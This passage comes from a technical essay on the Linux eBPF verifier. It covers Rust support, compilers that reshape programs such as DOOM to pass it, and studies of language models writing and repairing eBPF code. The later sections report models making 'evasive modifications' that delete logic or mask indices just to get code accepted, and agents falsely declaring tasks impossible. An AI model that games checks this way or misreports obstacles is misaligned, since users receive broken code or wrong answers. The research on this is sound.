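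Rust suits this plan because its compiler already inserts many checks. A bounds check compiles to a comparison and a jump to the panic code, so the verifier can use the comparison as evidence that the access after it is safe. The hard part is deciding what to do when a check fails.

BPF programs can already stop themselves by calling `bpf_throw`, but this skips the remaining code in the functions that are running. Suppose `foo` takes a lock, calls `bar`, and releases the lock when `bar` returns. If `bar` calls `bpf_throw`, `foo` never releases the lock. The verifier therefore rejects programs that could call `bpf_throw` while they hold a lock or another kernel resource. Since a Rust program can panic at almost any array access, this rule would exclude a lot of ordinary Rust.

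The solution is to run each function's clean-up code as that function exits. Rust's compiler can generate this code, and LLVM's *[BPF] Add exception handling support with .bpf_cleanup section* adds a table that the kernel uses to find it. Each 12-byte entry gives the start and end of a section of the program and the address of the matching clean-up code. In October 2026, Song presented the kernel part of the work at the Linux Plumbers Conference, including a new function, `bpf_unwind`, and changes to the verifier.

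Other parts of the plan were at different stages by then:

| Component | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Indirect jumps, whose target the program selects as it runs | In the kernel since the Linux kernel's December 2025 merge |
| Arguments and return values of up to 16 bytes | Working with the newest compiler |
| A library of data structures for arenas | In the kernel, but at an early stage |
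| Clean-up after a panic | Compiler support in LLVM, kernel patches presented |
| A more fundamental rewrite of the verifier | Still to be done, according to Starovoitov |

The larger return values also let programmers handle division by zero another way. Song's slides include a Rust function that returns either the quotient or an error code. The caller can then decide what to do, so the program doesn't need to use a false 0 or panic.

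If the verifier stops proving termination, the kernel will also need a reliable way to interrupt programs that run too long. A counter such as `may_goto` can end a loop, but only where the programmer or compiler has inserted it. Dwivedi suggested in 2024 that the kernel could later use the clean-up mechanism for exceptions to stop a program from outside. That is harder than handling a panic because a timer can interrupt a program between any two instructions, while the compiler knows in advance where a panic can happen.

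## Compilers that reshape large programs until the verifier accepts them

Starovoitov's plan for ordinary Rust depends on kernel changes, which take years to reach every machine. A compiler can avoid the wait if it turns ordinary code into a form that existing verifiers accept. The range of programs it can convert also shows whether the verifier's limits rule out some computations or only certain ways of writing them.

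BPF Capsule, which ayles described in September 2026, is a compiler and runtime for large programs written in C, C++ or `no_std` Rust (Rust without the standard library). The compiled programs load into an unmodified Linux kernel, pass its normal verifier and run through its normal just-in-time compiler.

### DOOM in an unmodified kernel

DOOM, a shooting game from 1993, breaks many of the verifier's rules. For example, it draws each scene with a recursive function that walks through a tree of map sections. With Capsule, the game's start-up, logic and drawing all run in the kernel. An ordinary program supplies the game's data file and the player's key presses, and receives a pointer to the finished picture.

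A single run of the BPF program advances the game by one step and produces a complete picture. The original game advances 35 times a second, so each step can take about 29 milliseconds at full speed.

*Flying the nest* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2024) presented an earlier port that ran DOOM on a home-made BPF virtual machine outside the kernel. The port showed that BPF's instructions are sufficient for the game, but not that the kernel's verifier would accept it.

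Capsule also runs the database SQLite, the compression library zlib, the language model program llama2.c, and interpreters for Lua, JavaScript and Python (CPython 3.14). The Lua and Python interpreters can inspect live packets at the network driver's hook. ayles has run programs on x86 and Arm processors.

Before writing the compiler, ayles trimmed DOOM by hand and then tried an interpreter. An interpreter gets around the verifier's limits easily because the game's instructions become data. A short loop fetches and executes them one at a time, much like the step-counter construction, and the verifier only has to check that loop. But the interpreter runs several real instructions for each game instruction, and ayles found it slow. A compiler removes this overhead by translating the game's instructions in advance.

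### Recursion and pointers as data

ayles built the compiler around "regions and fibers". In programming generally, a region is a part of memory or code that software handles as a unit. A fiber is a task that keeps its own stack, so it can stop at chosen points and continue later.

The following example uses standard techniques to show how a compiler can remove recursion and pointers. It isn't Capsule's own code. The original C function adds up the values in a tree:

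```c
u32 sum(struct node *n)
{
    if (!n)
        return 0;
    return n->value + sum(n->left) + sum(n->right);
}
```

The verifier rejects this function because it calls itself. It would also reject the pointers, because it cannot determine what an address loaded from the program's own data points to. The reshaped version keeps everything in one block of map memory and replaces each pointer with a number from 1 to 4,095, or with 0 for an empty branch.

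```c
struct machine {
    u32 top, total;
    u32 stack[1024];
    u32 value[4096], left[4096], right[4096];
};

static int step(struct machine *m)
{
    u32 n;

    if (m->top == 0)
        return 1;                           /* finished */
    n = m->stack[--m->top & 1023] & 4095;   /* next node */
    if (n == 0)
        return 0;                           /* empty branch */
    m->total += m->value[n];
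    m->stack[m->top++ & 1023] = m->left[n];
    m->stack[m->top++ & 1023] = m->right[n];
    return 0;
}
```

`step` contains no loop and no recursion. A list of nodes still to visit replaces the chain of function calls, so neither the eight-level call limit nor the 512-byte stack matters. `& 4095` keeps only the lowest 12 bits of a number, so the result is always a valid index.

The kernel then has to call `step` until it returns 1. A tree of 4,095 nodes has 4,096 empty branches, so this takes 8,191 rounds, plus one to find that nothing is left. The verifier's work doesn't depend on the size of the tree, because it treats everything the program loads from map memory as unknown, and so its analysis of one round covers the rest.

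Linux 5.15, released in 2021, is Capsule's oldest supported target. It lacks `bpf_loop`, iterators, `may_goto` and arenas, but has `bpf_for_each_map_elem`, which calls a function once for every entry in a map. A map with 10,000 entries would be enough for the tree. Capsule's profile for each kind of target determines which kernel features the compiler may use.

A program the size of DOOM also has to stay below the limit of one million processed instructions. In Linux 5.15, it can be split using global functions or tail calls, but both normally discard the verifier's information about values passed between the parts. This matters little if the program keeps its data in its own memory and masks every index, because the verifier then needs almost no information about those values.

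### What acceptance still guarantees

As with ePass, the kernel does not have to trust the compiler, because the verifier checks the final bytecode. But several of the verifier's rules cover less than they appear to when a program keeps its data and stack in its own block of memory.

| Rule | What acceptance guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bounds | The program stays out of memory it may not use | One of its arrays overflows into another |
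| Termination | Every run ends | A run ends before the work is complete |
| Stack size | The kernel's stack does not overflow | The program's own stack overwrites its other data |
| No reads before writes | The program does not read unset registers | A variable contains a value left over from an earlier call |

The tree example has a fault of this kind. If the list of waiting nodes grows beyond 1,024 entries, the next entry overwrites the first, and the total is wrong. The verifier accepts the program because every access stays inside the block.

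Ordinary eBPF programs can have the same problem, since the verifier generally checks an access against the bounds of the whole map entry, not those of each field. But they usually keep much less of their data in map entries. In a large C program moved into the kernel, almost every array and pointer would lie inside the block, so the verifier would miss most of the program's memory errors.

Such errors can still be serious. Heartbleed, a bug found in 2014 in the encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's own memory without touching the operating system. A packet filter with a similar bug could reveal data from earlier packets or let an attacker change its decisions.

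With an interpreter, the verifier checks even less of what the program does. It analyses the Python interpreter but treats the Python script as data, so it cannot reject a script for an endless loop. The interpreter has to stop such a loop at run time.

### Replacing a nested loop with a table

Compilers can also avoid the verifier's limits by choosing a different algorithm. Evans (2026), in *We Put an L7 Firewall in the Kernel*, describes a commercial firewall that blocks web requests if a header contains a forbidden name, such as an unwanted crawler's. The obvious method searches the header for each name in turn. With 4,000 names and a 200-byte header, it would check up to 800,000 starting positions.

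The firewall instead combines all the names into one table, using a method called Aho–Corasick. Each row of the table stands for what the search has matched so far, for example "the last three bytes were GPT". For each new byte, the program looks up the current row and finds the number of the next one:

```
row = table[row][next byte of the header]
```

The whole search is now one loop of 200 iterations, however many names there are. The table can have up to 32,767 rows. At that size, it would be about 16.8 megabytes if each row stored a two-byte number for every possible byte value. When an administrator changes the rules, software outside the kernel builds a new table within seconds and swaps it in.

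Linux has several ways to run nested loops, so Evans overstates the case in calling this the only form of matching that the verifier would admit. One short loop is certainly easier to verify, though, and it is also fast. In one measurement, half of the decisions took less than 200 nanoseconds.

*Enforcing Application-Layer Policies in eBPF* (Brandner, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes Beeline, a system that generates whole eBPF programs from high-level rules. It is built for service meshes, which manage traffic between the small services that make up a large application. A mesh normally sends each message through a separate proxy program. Beeline's programs instead enforce the rules in the kernel, leaving the few that Beeline doesn't support to the proxy. This cut the median request delay by up to a factor of six. According to Evans, the team surveyed 2,417 open-source projects and found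 that 89 per cent of the rules in use could run in eBPF without changes to the kernel.

The remaining 11 per cent depends on what this generator supports as well as on what eBPF can compute. It may also include rules that are possible in eBPF but too slow to be worth moving into the kernel.

### K2: searching for a smaller program

*Synthesizing Safe and Efficient Kernel Extensions for Packet Processing* (Xu, Wong and colleagues, 2021) presents K2, which starts with a program that clang has already compiled and looks for an equivalent one that is shorter or faster. Ordinary compilers have trouble with this because a correct optimisation can produce code that the verifier rejects. For example, a compiler can usually merge two neighbouring one-byte writes into a two-byte write, but the verifier rejects the merged write if it goes to an odd address on the eBPF stack.

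K2 makes small random changes, such as replacing an instruction or deleting one, and gives each new version a cost:

cost = α × error + β × size or running time + γ × safety penalty

The error is zero if the new program always gives the same results as the original. K2 first runs the new program on a set of test inputs. If it passes them all, a solver looks for an input on which the two programs differ, and K2 adds any it finds to the tests. K2 checks safety in a similar way.

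K2 always accepts a version with a lower cost than the current one. If K2 is as likely to propose a change as its reverse, it accepts a version whose cost is higher by d with probability e^(−kd), where k is a constant. With k = 1 and d = 2, that probability is about 14 per cent. Accepting some higher-cost versions matters because the route to a better program may pass through a wrong or unsafe one.

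Comparing whole programs every time would make the solver far too slow, so K2 works on short stretches of code, using what is known about the values that enter each stretch. For one Cilium program of 94 instructions, this and other shortcuts reduced the average comparison time from more than a day to about 7 milliseconds.

Xu and colleagues tested K2 on 19 programs from the Linux kernel, Facebook, Cilium and an academic project. K2's versions were 6 to 26 per cent shorter than clang's shortest, and 13.95 per cent shorter on average. K2 usually needed about 22 minutes to find its shortest version of a program. For Facebook's load balancer, it took 46 hours to find a version with 1,607 instructions, compared with 1,771 in clang's shortest. The kernel accepted all 38 optimised programs that the researchers loaded.

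K2 handles only programs without loops and starts from programs that already work, so its results are little help in determining which computations the verifier excludes. Its savings could bring a program slightly over a limit back under it, but not one that needs ten times the budget. The tests do confirm that acceptance can depend on the form of the code. The load balancer failed to load when clang compiled it at `-O1`, although the same source loaded at `-O2`.

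*EPSO* (2025) avoids most of the search by storing useful replacements as rules. Its 795 rules made programs on average 24.37 per cent shorter than clang's, and it beat K2 on every benchmark. All its optimised programs passed the verifier. *Kops* (2026) points out that optimisers like these can use only eBPF's own instructions. The kernel's just-in-time compiler does almost no optimisation, so a long sequence of eBPF instructions stays long in the native code.

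### Why Cilium's code grows

In *Quantifying the Code-Size Overhead of eBPF JIT Compilation*, Duong, Sun and Su compiled Cilium's seven packet-handling programs to both eBPF and native code, for Linux 6.19 on x86-64, and counted the instructions after each stage of compilation. The counts stayed nearly the same through the general optimisation stage and diverged in the last stage, where the compiler chooses instructions for a particular machine.

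| Operation | Native code | eBPF after the kernel's translation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing one byte with a constant | 1 instruction | 3 instructions |
| Calculating the address of an array element | 1 instruction | 4 instructions |
| Copying a 16-byte IPv6 address | 4 instructions | More than 40 instructions |

These examples are particularly costly patterns, so they don't show how much a whole program grows. Duong and colleagues attribute the gap partly to eBPF's instruction set, which has few registers and no one-byte comparison, for example, and partly to optimisations the compiler misses. The long IPv6 copy is a missed optimisation, because eBPF has eight-byte loads and stores. They conclude that developers could fix a large part of the gap in the compiler now.

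The verifier's share is harder to determine, because the comparison removes most of its direct effects. Duong and colleagues disabled the changes the verifier makes to a program after checking it, except dead-code removal. Where Cilium uses inline assembly to satisfy the verifier, they put assembly of similar size in the native version. Any bounds check that Cilium's developers added to the source for the verifier appears in both versions, so it doesn't widen the gap.

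The verifier may also be one reason some compiler optimisations are missing. Duong and colleagues note that its rules could limit which ones developers can add. For example, K2 had to avoid the two-byte write. Missing optimisations also leave the bytecode longer, which can itself cause a rejection.

Duong and colleagues could not time the two versions, because the native one cannot run in the kernel. A separate measurement in APNIC's *Demystifying performance of eBPF network applications* suggests how much inefficient copying can slow a program. Copying 1 kilobyte took 340 nanoseconds in an eBPF program and 32 in a kernel module, and the difference came from the instructions the just-in-time compiler produced.

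### What a compiler cannot recover

Capsule gets a kernel from 2021 to accept a Python interpreter, which can then run any calculation Python can express that fits in the available memory and number of steps. The verifier's limits on loops, recursion and program length therefore exclude almost no calculation that would be practical in a kernel. Blum's theorem allows for functions whose programs would have to become enormously longer, but ordinary applications such as games and databases have not turned out to be among them.

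The verifier limits how programmers can write, and hiding those limits takes extensive compiler transformations. Replacing recursion with an explicit stack means reorganising the whole function and everything that calls it. By Felleisen's definition, a construct that takes this much reorganisation to remove adds expressive power, even if it adds no new computable functions. K2 and Capsule also differ in what they preserve. K2 keeps a program in a form the verifier can analyse, while reshaping like that in the tree example obscures the program's structure.

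DOOM is also an easy case because it works almost entirely on its own data. A compiler can replace a pointer to a tree node with a number because the node belongs to the program. It can't do the same with a kernel lock or a reference to a running process, because the kernel needs the real object and the verifier must check that the program will release it. If the rules allow only one lock at a time, rearranging the program's own memory won't let it hold two.

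## Language models as authors of eBPF code

A compiler transforms a program by fixed rules, and if the rules are correct, the result does the same thing as the original. A language model can also rewrite a program until the verifier accepts it. The model doesn't need a rule for each kind of rejection, so it can attempt repairs that no compiler performs, but it may change what the program does.

Models that write eBPF usually work in a loop. The model writes a program, a compiler turns it into bytecode, and a tool tries to load it. If the compiler or verifier rejects the program, the tool returns the error message and the model writes another version. The loop stops when the program loads or the attempts run out. A coding agent runs this loop itself, choosing which commands to run and which files to read.

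*KEN* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system for writing eBPF code with a language model. A user described a task in English, and the model wrote a script for bpftrace, a high-level tracing language that compiles to eBPF. A model also wrote conditions that must hold before and after each kernel function the script used, and a separate tool checked whether the script met them. KEN included errors from this tool and the verifier in its next request to the model. It produced correct programs for 80 per cent of the test prompts, compared with 30 per cent for a model without these checks, though one incorrect program passed every check.

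The project continued under the name Kgent. *Kernel Extensions Large Language Model Agent*, a 2024 slide deck by Zheng, Yang and colleagues, shows typical ChatGPT mistakes, including wrong helper functions and attachment points. Other programs passed the compiler and the verifier but ignored IPv6 traffic or read port numbers in the wrong byte order. Network packets store the high byte of a port number first, while common processors expect the low byte first. A filter for port 80 that omits the conversion looks for port 20,480 instead. It still passes the verifier because it reads only memory it is allowed to read.

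### Repairing 75 rejected programs

Zheng and colleagues, who reproduced 235 verifier rejections, also built a benchmark of 75 tasks to measure how well models repair them. They designed 40 of the tasks around a particular proof that the verifier requires, and cut the other 35 down from open-source projects such as Cilium. A repair counts only if the program loads, passes functional tests and passes a further check that it preserves the meaning of the source.

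The model receives the faulty program with either the verifier's raw log or a diagnostic from a tool called bpfix. At its most detailed setting, the log contains the abstract state after every instruction, and bpfix searches these states for the place where the program lost the proof it needed. For the program in which merged branches hid a packet pointer's type, the log lists register r5 first as a packet pointer and then, just before the rejected read, as the number 40. The verifier's final message mentions only the read, while bpfix also reports the earlier change and suggests deriving the pointer again before using it.

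The diagnostic helped all three models that Zheng and colleagues tested. These were Qwen3.6 27B and the much smaller Qwen2.5 3B, both from Alibaba, and GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. This is how their first attempts ended:

| Model and input | No program, or did not compile | Verifier refused it | Failed functional tests | Failed check of meaning | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B, raw log | 3 | 19 | 9 | 22 | 22 |
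| Qwen3.6 27B, diagnostic | 1 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 38 |
| GLM 5.2, raw log | 1 | 10 | 11 | 25 | 28 |
| GLM 5.2, diagnostic | 1 | 5 | 9 | 22 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, raw log | 10 | 62 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, diagnostic | 14 | 39 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

For the two larger models, the verifier was a smaller obstacle than the later tests. Given the raw verifier log, GLM 5.2 got 64 of its 75 programs to load, but 36 of those then failed a later test. Counting only successful loads would have put its score at 85 per cent instead of 37. The 3B model mostly failed at the verifier, and three of the raw logs were too long for it to process.

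Qwen3.6 27B made more repairs when it could try again after seeing why its first attempt had failed, rising from 22 to 30 with the raw log and from 38 to 44 with the diagnostic. GLM 5.2 scored 52 and 47 after a retry. The paper's wording is unclear about which score belongs to the diagnostic, but the gap between them shrank from ten tasks to five.

None of these models is the strongest available, and all but GLM 5.2 are small or mid-sized open models, so the best models could score higher. The models also had only one or two attempts, far fewer than a coding agent normally makes.

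Zheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to showing where the proof was lost. Their comparison can't fully establish this, because the diagnostic also names the missing proof and suggests what to do next. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) tested these kinds of information separately in TextWorld, an environment of text-based games. Telling a model where its mistake was did not help enough unless the feedback also listed the actions it could take instead. The list worked about equally well as prose or as a structured record. If the same holds for eBPF, the advice in bpfix's diagnostics may matter as much as the location.

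### Repairs that change the program

A model can satisfy the verifier without solving the original problem. Suppose a program counts events in a ten-entry array called `count`. It reads an unsigned number `idx` from a map and adds 1 to `count[idx]`. The software that fills the map only stores numbers from 0 to 9, but the verifier can't know this and rejects the access. Each of the following edits removes the reason for the rejection:

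| Edit | Effect when `idx` is between 0 and 9 |
|---|---|
| Add `if (idx > 9) return 0;` before the access | None |
| Add `idx &= 7;` before the access | The program counts 8 as 0, and 9 as 1 |
| Delete the access | The program counts nothing |

The second edit would pass any test that uses only the numbers 0 to 7. The third is the simplest and works for almost any rejected access. A repair loop that stops as soon as the program loads has no basis for choosing the first edit over the other two.

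In *MorphSched*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes process schedulers, in which they observed models removing a program's core logic to get it past the verifier. They call this "evasive modification". They also describe the opposite pattern, "defensive accumulation", in which a model responds to each error by adding another check and never removes the old ones. The extra checks slow down code that runs at every scheduling decision, and can eventually push the program over the verifier's limits. The paper does not count how often either happens. Some failures of the meaning check in the 75-task benchmark may be evasive repairs, but others could be ordinary mistakes.

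MorphSched tries to prevent both habits by saving each version of the program along with the verifier's response. If errors keep accumulating along one line of edits, it returns to an earlier version and gives the model a summary of what to avoid. This discourages the model from repeating a bad repair, but a shortened program that loads at the first attempt would not trigger a rollback. MorphSched catches such programs only if they perform badly when it runs them.

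### A maintainer's view of coding agents

Starovoitov raised the subject with other kernel developers in Zagreb on 4 May 2026, at bpfconf (2026), a small workshop for BPF developers. Alden quotes him as calling the talk "less of a presentation, more of a scream of realization". He worried that models and coding agents were changing programming so much that they could make BPF obsolete if it did not adapt.

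In Starovoitov's experience, agents often take a rejection for a fundamental limit of eBPF and give up. The mistake is easy to make because a verifier error about an infinite loop or an oversized program reads like a rule about what eBPF allows. Yet a small change, such as adding an iterator, may be enough to get the program accepted. An agent that doesn't know this may tell its user that the task is impossible in eBPF, or move the work out of the kernel.

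Starovoitov also pointed out that verifier logs can run to megabytes. Models read text in tokens, which average roughly four characters in English, so one megabyte is about 250,000 tokens. Such a log can fill much or all of a model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, and most of the log describes instructions unrelated to the error.

The third difficulty is testing. An agent can run most programs in the environment where it writes them, but loading an eBPF program requires special permissions and a suitable kernel, so the agent needs a virtual machine.

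These are one maintainer's observations, without counts or a comparison of models, and were part of the case for running ordinary Rust in BPF. Other kernel developers are more optimistic about agents. *shirudo* (Borkmann and Fastabend, 2026), an abstract for October's Linux Plumbers Conference, describes a system that uses BPF to protect running machines from newly found security holes until their owners can install a proper fix. Borkmann and Fastabend call an agent working closely with an operator the "natural author" of these temporary patches. They deliberately left out a configuration language because they think agents work far better with code, though they offer no measurements either.

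### Writing schedulers

More systematic evidence comes from schedulers, which choose the task each processor core runs next. Since Linux 6.12, a framework called sched_ext has let eBPF programs act as schedulers. If such a program leaves tasks waiting too long, the kernel can remove it and return to the default scheduler.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agentic OS*, gave the coding agent Claude Code an empty folder and asked it three times to write a simple first-in, first-out scheduler in eBPF. Only the first attempt succeeded. It took 33 minutes and at least 15 rounds of changes, and cost $6 in model fees. They estimate an expert would need about five minutes. The second attempt produced pseudocode, and the third produced a program that only recorded scheduling events. The agent had full administrator access and could have crashed the machine during testing.

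Their own system, SchedCP, gives an agent performance data, a library of existing schedulers and a safer way to test new ones. Generating a scheduler with it took 2.5 minutes and cost $0.45. The two figures come from different tasks, and SchedCP's agent could reuse code from the library, so they don't measure how much better the agent became at satisfying the verifier. SchedCP's largest reported speed-up, 1.79 times for compiling the Linux kernel, came from choosing and configuring existing schedulers. A newly written scheduler cut the average delay by 20 per cent for batches of jobs that included one long job.

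A scheduler can pass the verifier and still never run some tasks. SchedCP therefore adds a static check for starvation and unfairness, and tests each scheduler in a small virtual machine. It then introduces the scheduler gradually and withdraws it if performance falls.

MorphSched, published just over a year later, used GPT-5.5 to write complete schedulers for 120 combinations of machine, main program and background load. All the final schedulers passed the verifier without manual edits. They improved the main program's performance by an average of 26.5 per cent over Linux's default scheduler. Zhang and colleagues also tried Qwen 3.7 Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro on six of these combinations, and both models produced working schedulers that beat the default in all six.

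For a selection of 24 cases, they report what happened at each attempt:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Did not compile or pass the verifier | 12 |
| Ran, but missed the performance target | 33 |
| Accepted | 24 |

Only 17 per cent of these attempts failed at the compiler or the verifier. The true rate is probably higher, because when a case had several runs, the researchers chose a successful one if they could. The models also had a lot of help from MorphSched, which supplies a working project with 670 lines of code, lets the model write only four files, and lists the exact form of 58 kernel functions. The resulting schedulers were less likely to run into the complexity limit because they have only a few hundred lines, while some handwritten ones have more than 16,000.

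MorphSched's performance target also requires background programs to keep a set share of their normal speed. Otherwise, a scheduler could make the main program faster by starving everything else, and the verifier would accept it. In one case, the slowest 1 per cent of requests to the Redis database took at least 14.1 milliseconds before the new scheduler and at least 10.9 milliseconds with it, while the background load kept 89 per cent of its speed.

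### Translations with a proof of equivalence

When a working program already exists, it can serve as an exact standard for what the new one should do. Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026), in *HEIMDALL*, use this to translate eBPF programs from C into Rust with the Aya library. Their system, Heimdall, has six stages:

1. A model translates the C source into Rust.
2. The Rust compiler and the kernel's verifier check the result, and any errors go back to the model.
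3. A static check rejects code that avoids Aya's safe interfaces.
4. A symbolic execution tool runs the bytecode of both programs with symbols in place of values. For every path, it produces formulas for the return value, the contents of the maps and the events the program reports.
5. A solver called Z3 looks for an input on which the two programs differ. If none exists, they are equivalent.
6. If Z3 finds a difference, a model decides whether the translation is wrong or the original C program has a bug. A faulty translation goes back for repair, while a suspected bug goes to a developer.

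The proof assumes that every call to a helper function succeeds and that uninitialised memory contains zeros. Without these assumptions, a Rust program that handles a failed call properly would count as different from a C program that ignores the failure. The equivalence therefore covers only normal operation, and the Rust version may behave differently, preferably better, where the C version ignores a failed call or reads uninitialised memory.

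With Claude Opus 4.6 running as an agent, Heimdall proved 109 of 115 translations equivalent, averaging $3.04 and 17.7 minutes each. Dasu and colleagues also ran ten of the translated programs 100 times each alongside the originals, and the outputs matched every time. The translations' bytecode is on average 2.91 times as large as the originals', and most of the ten tested programs ran more slowly, by up to 89 per cent.

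Dasu and colleagues tested the same agents with and without Heimdall on a harder set of 51 programs. The last column counts translations that passed the verifier, the static check and the equivalence check.

| Model and setting | Passed the verifier | Proved equivalent | Passed all three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, alone | 49 | 11 | 6 |
| Sonnet 4.6, alone | 39 | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, alone | 47 | 6 | 3 |
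| Gemini 3 Flash, alone | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Opus 4.6, with Heimdall | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| Sonnet 4.6, with Heimdall | 51 | 49 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4, with Heimdall | 51 | 36 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with Heimdall | 51 | 44 | 40 |

Even without Heimdall's feedback, these agents got between 71 and 96 per cent of their programs past the verifier, and with the feedback every program passed. The task was easier than writing new programs, because the C originals already passed and the agents could copy their structure. Across all 109 successful translations, the agent ran the compiler about five times per program and the equivalence check four times, but the verifier fewer than twice. Newer models have since replaced the four models tested.

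The low scores in the last column exaggerate how often the unaided agents produced programs that behaved wrongly. Nobody had told the agents Heimdall's rules for using Aya, and some breaches of those rules are matters of style. The equivalence check is also strict. Across all the settings that Dasu and colleagues tested, 27 per cent of equivalence failures arose because one version kept a value in a global variable and the other kept it in a map. But 36 per cent involved a wrong value stored in a map, a real change in behaviour that neither the compiler nor the verifier detected.

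Heimdall also found nine bugs in the original C programs, all of which the verifier accepts. Developers have confirmed and fixed eight of the bugs. One was in the tool `filetop`, which copied 4,096 bytes for every filename, however short, and so exposed kernel addresses that help attackers. The bug not yet fixed is in BMC, the Memcached cache. Two of its programs return 2 to let a packet through, which means "pass" at the network driver's hook but "drop" at the hook where these programs run.

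The proofs don't show that a program does what its author intended. If the model faithfully copies a logical mistake from the C version, the two versions are equivalent and the mistake remains. Heimdall's method can't check a new program, because there is no original to compare it with.

Of the six translations without a complete proof, three were too large for the equivalence check. For the other three, including BMC, Heimdall proved some of the program's entry points equivalent but ran out of time or memory on the rest. Its symbolic execution, like the verifier, follows paths whose number can double with every branch, and it stops at 50,000 paths.

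## Does cheap rewriting make a strict verifier affordable?

A scheduler developer had spent hours debugging one of the false rejections that Veritas found. A coding agent might get such a program accepted in minutes, for a few dollars. If agents can work around most false rejections this way, the rejections matter less than when people had to do it by hand, and kernel developers have less reason to make the verifier more permissive.

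This argument has four premises:

1. Every useful safe program has an equivalent that the verifier accepts.
2. A machine can find that equivalent cheaply.
3. The rewritten program still does what its author wanted.
4. Acceptance means as much when the author tries many variants as when the author tries one.

The conclusion needs all four. If the third fails, for instance, the agent has replaced a refused program with a wrong one.

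### Whether an acceptable version exists

For programs that work on their own data, the first premise is close to true, since ayles got even DOOM and a Python interpreter past an unmodified verifier. Programs that handle kernel objects are harder. Suppose a program has to move an item between two lists, each with its own lock, so that no other processor ever finds the item in both lists or in neither. The usual rule allows only one lock at a time, so the program can't hold both. A rewrite can protect both lists with a single lock, which causes more waiting, but only if the lists belong to the program rather than the kernel.

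A program rewritten to pass the verifier may also do less than the original. BMC's developers got their cache accepted partly by not storing values longer than 1,000 bytes.

A possible reply is that the code the verifier rejects doesn't have to run in the kernel. *Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!* (Solleza, Adam and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to domain-specific languages, which are small languages for one kind of task. The aim is for their compilers to produce only programs that the verifier accepts. For each basic operation that must run in the kernel, the language's developers write a tiny eBPF function that reads the necessary data and passes it to an ordinary program outside the kernel. A language has a limited number of these operations, so the developers can test every function against the verifier in advance.

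One of their examples is a database-style query for slow system calls, which finds the longest duration of each type of call in each process for each second. Two small eBPF programs, one run at the start of every call and one at the end, report the process, the type of call and the time. The ordinary program matches the reports and calculates the durations, with no restrictions on its loops.

This works for tasks that can wait for data to leave the kernel. A packet filter has to decide before the packet moves on, and sending every packet out for a decision would lose most of the speed gained by filtering in the kernel. Solleza and colleagues acknowledge that the minimal split seldom performs well, and they say that designing a compiler to find better splits is an open problem. In a preliminary test, their tool for monitoring queries performed nearly as well as programs that eBPF experts had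 tuned by hand.

The first premise therefore holds for most calculations if "equivalent" means "gives the same results". It is weaker if the rewritten program must also be as fast or use kernel objects in the same way.

### What the search costs

Agents have written or translated eBPF programs for 45 cents to 6 dollars each, which supports the second premise. However, Starovoitov has seen agents give up after the verifier rejects a program.

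The simplest method is to generate candidates and submit each one to the verifier until one passes. Solleza and colleagues consider this far too slow because there are so many possible programs. But they also cite the kernel's documentation, according to which loading a program is the only way to find out whether the verifier will accept it. Any automatic method therefore involves some trial and error.

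The total verification time depends on how the author chooses candidate programs. At the speed Starovoitov reported in 2019, the verifier needs about a tenth of a second for a program that uses its whole budget of a million processed instructions. An agent that makes five attempts at such a program waits half a second. A blind search that changes five of its instructions, with 100 options for each, has 10 billion candidates and would take about 32 years. Verification time therefore rules out blind search but hardly affects an author that reads the error messages.

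A tool could avoid most submissions to the verifier by predicting its decision. K2 does this with a hand-made model of the verifier's rules, but nobody has written a full specification of those rules, so a program can satisfy the model and still fail. Another approach mechanically translates the verifier's source code into logical formulas. Researchers have used it to check parts of the verifier, but according to Solleza and colleagues, the formulas take too much computation to solve every time somebody compiles a program.

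Even with a short list of operations, a compiler might try to move them into the kernel one after another and stop at the verifier's first rejection. Solleza and colleagues point out that this ends the search too early, because two operations can pass together even if they fail separately.

The search may also have to start again when a new kernel rejects a program that the old one accepted. An agent can easily repeat the rewriting, but someone then has to confirm again that the program works.

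### Whether the program still does its job

The third premise has the weakest support. When Zheng and colleagues gave two larger models the verifier's raw log, more than half of the repairs that loaded failed a later test.

When the verifier rejects a program that is safe and correct, that program can serve as the standard for checking a rewritten version. A tool can compare the two, much as Heimdall compared Rust translations with C originals. Heimdall's originals had all passed the verifier, but the comparison works on bytecode and doesn't in principle require the original to have passed.

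The comparison is difficult in two common situations. The first is when a program's safety depends on a fact outside its code, as with the event counter whose indices other software keeps between 0 and 9. Adding `if (idx > 9) return 0;` is the right repair, but when `idx` is 10, the old program writes outside the array and the new one returns 0. The tool can show that the two are equivalent only if someone specifies that `idx` never exceeds 9.

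The other is a program that exceeded the complexity limit. Heimdall's comparison has to follow a program's paths, as the verifier does, so it is most likely to fail on the large programs that need the most rewriting.

When a model writes a program from an English description, there is no original program to compare it with, so the author has to rely on tests. Easier rewriting then moves work from writing to testing. A strict verifier is practical in this case only if good tests are also easy to produce, and tests for kernel programs require a virtual machine, realistic traffic or load, and a clear idea of what the program should do.

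### What acceptance means after many attempts

The fourth premise concerns safety. Let u be the share of submitted programs that are unsafe, f the false-acceptance rate (the share of unsafe programs that the verifier accepts) and a the share of safe programs that it accepts. Out of N submissions, the verifier accepts u·f·N unsafe programs and (1 − u)·a·N safe ones. The unsafe share of accepted programs is therefore

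S = u·f / (u·f + (1 − u)·a)

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same formula, with a = 1, for mathematical solutions that a language model writes and an automatic checker filters.

Nobody has measured these rates for the Linux verifier, so the following example uses invented values: u = 0.2, f = 0.001, and 100,000 submissions.

| | a = 0.8 | a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe programs accepted | 20 | 20 |
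| Safe programs accepted | 64,000 | 32,000 |
| Unsafe share of accepted programs | 0.03% | 0.06% |

The verifier in the right-hand column refuses more safe programs but catches no more unsafe ones, so the unsafe share doubles. Strictness lowers the share only if it reduces f by a larger factor than a, because

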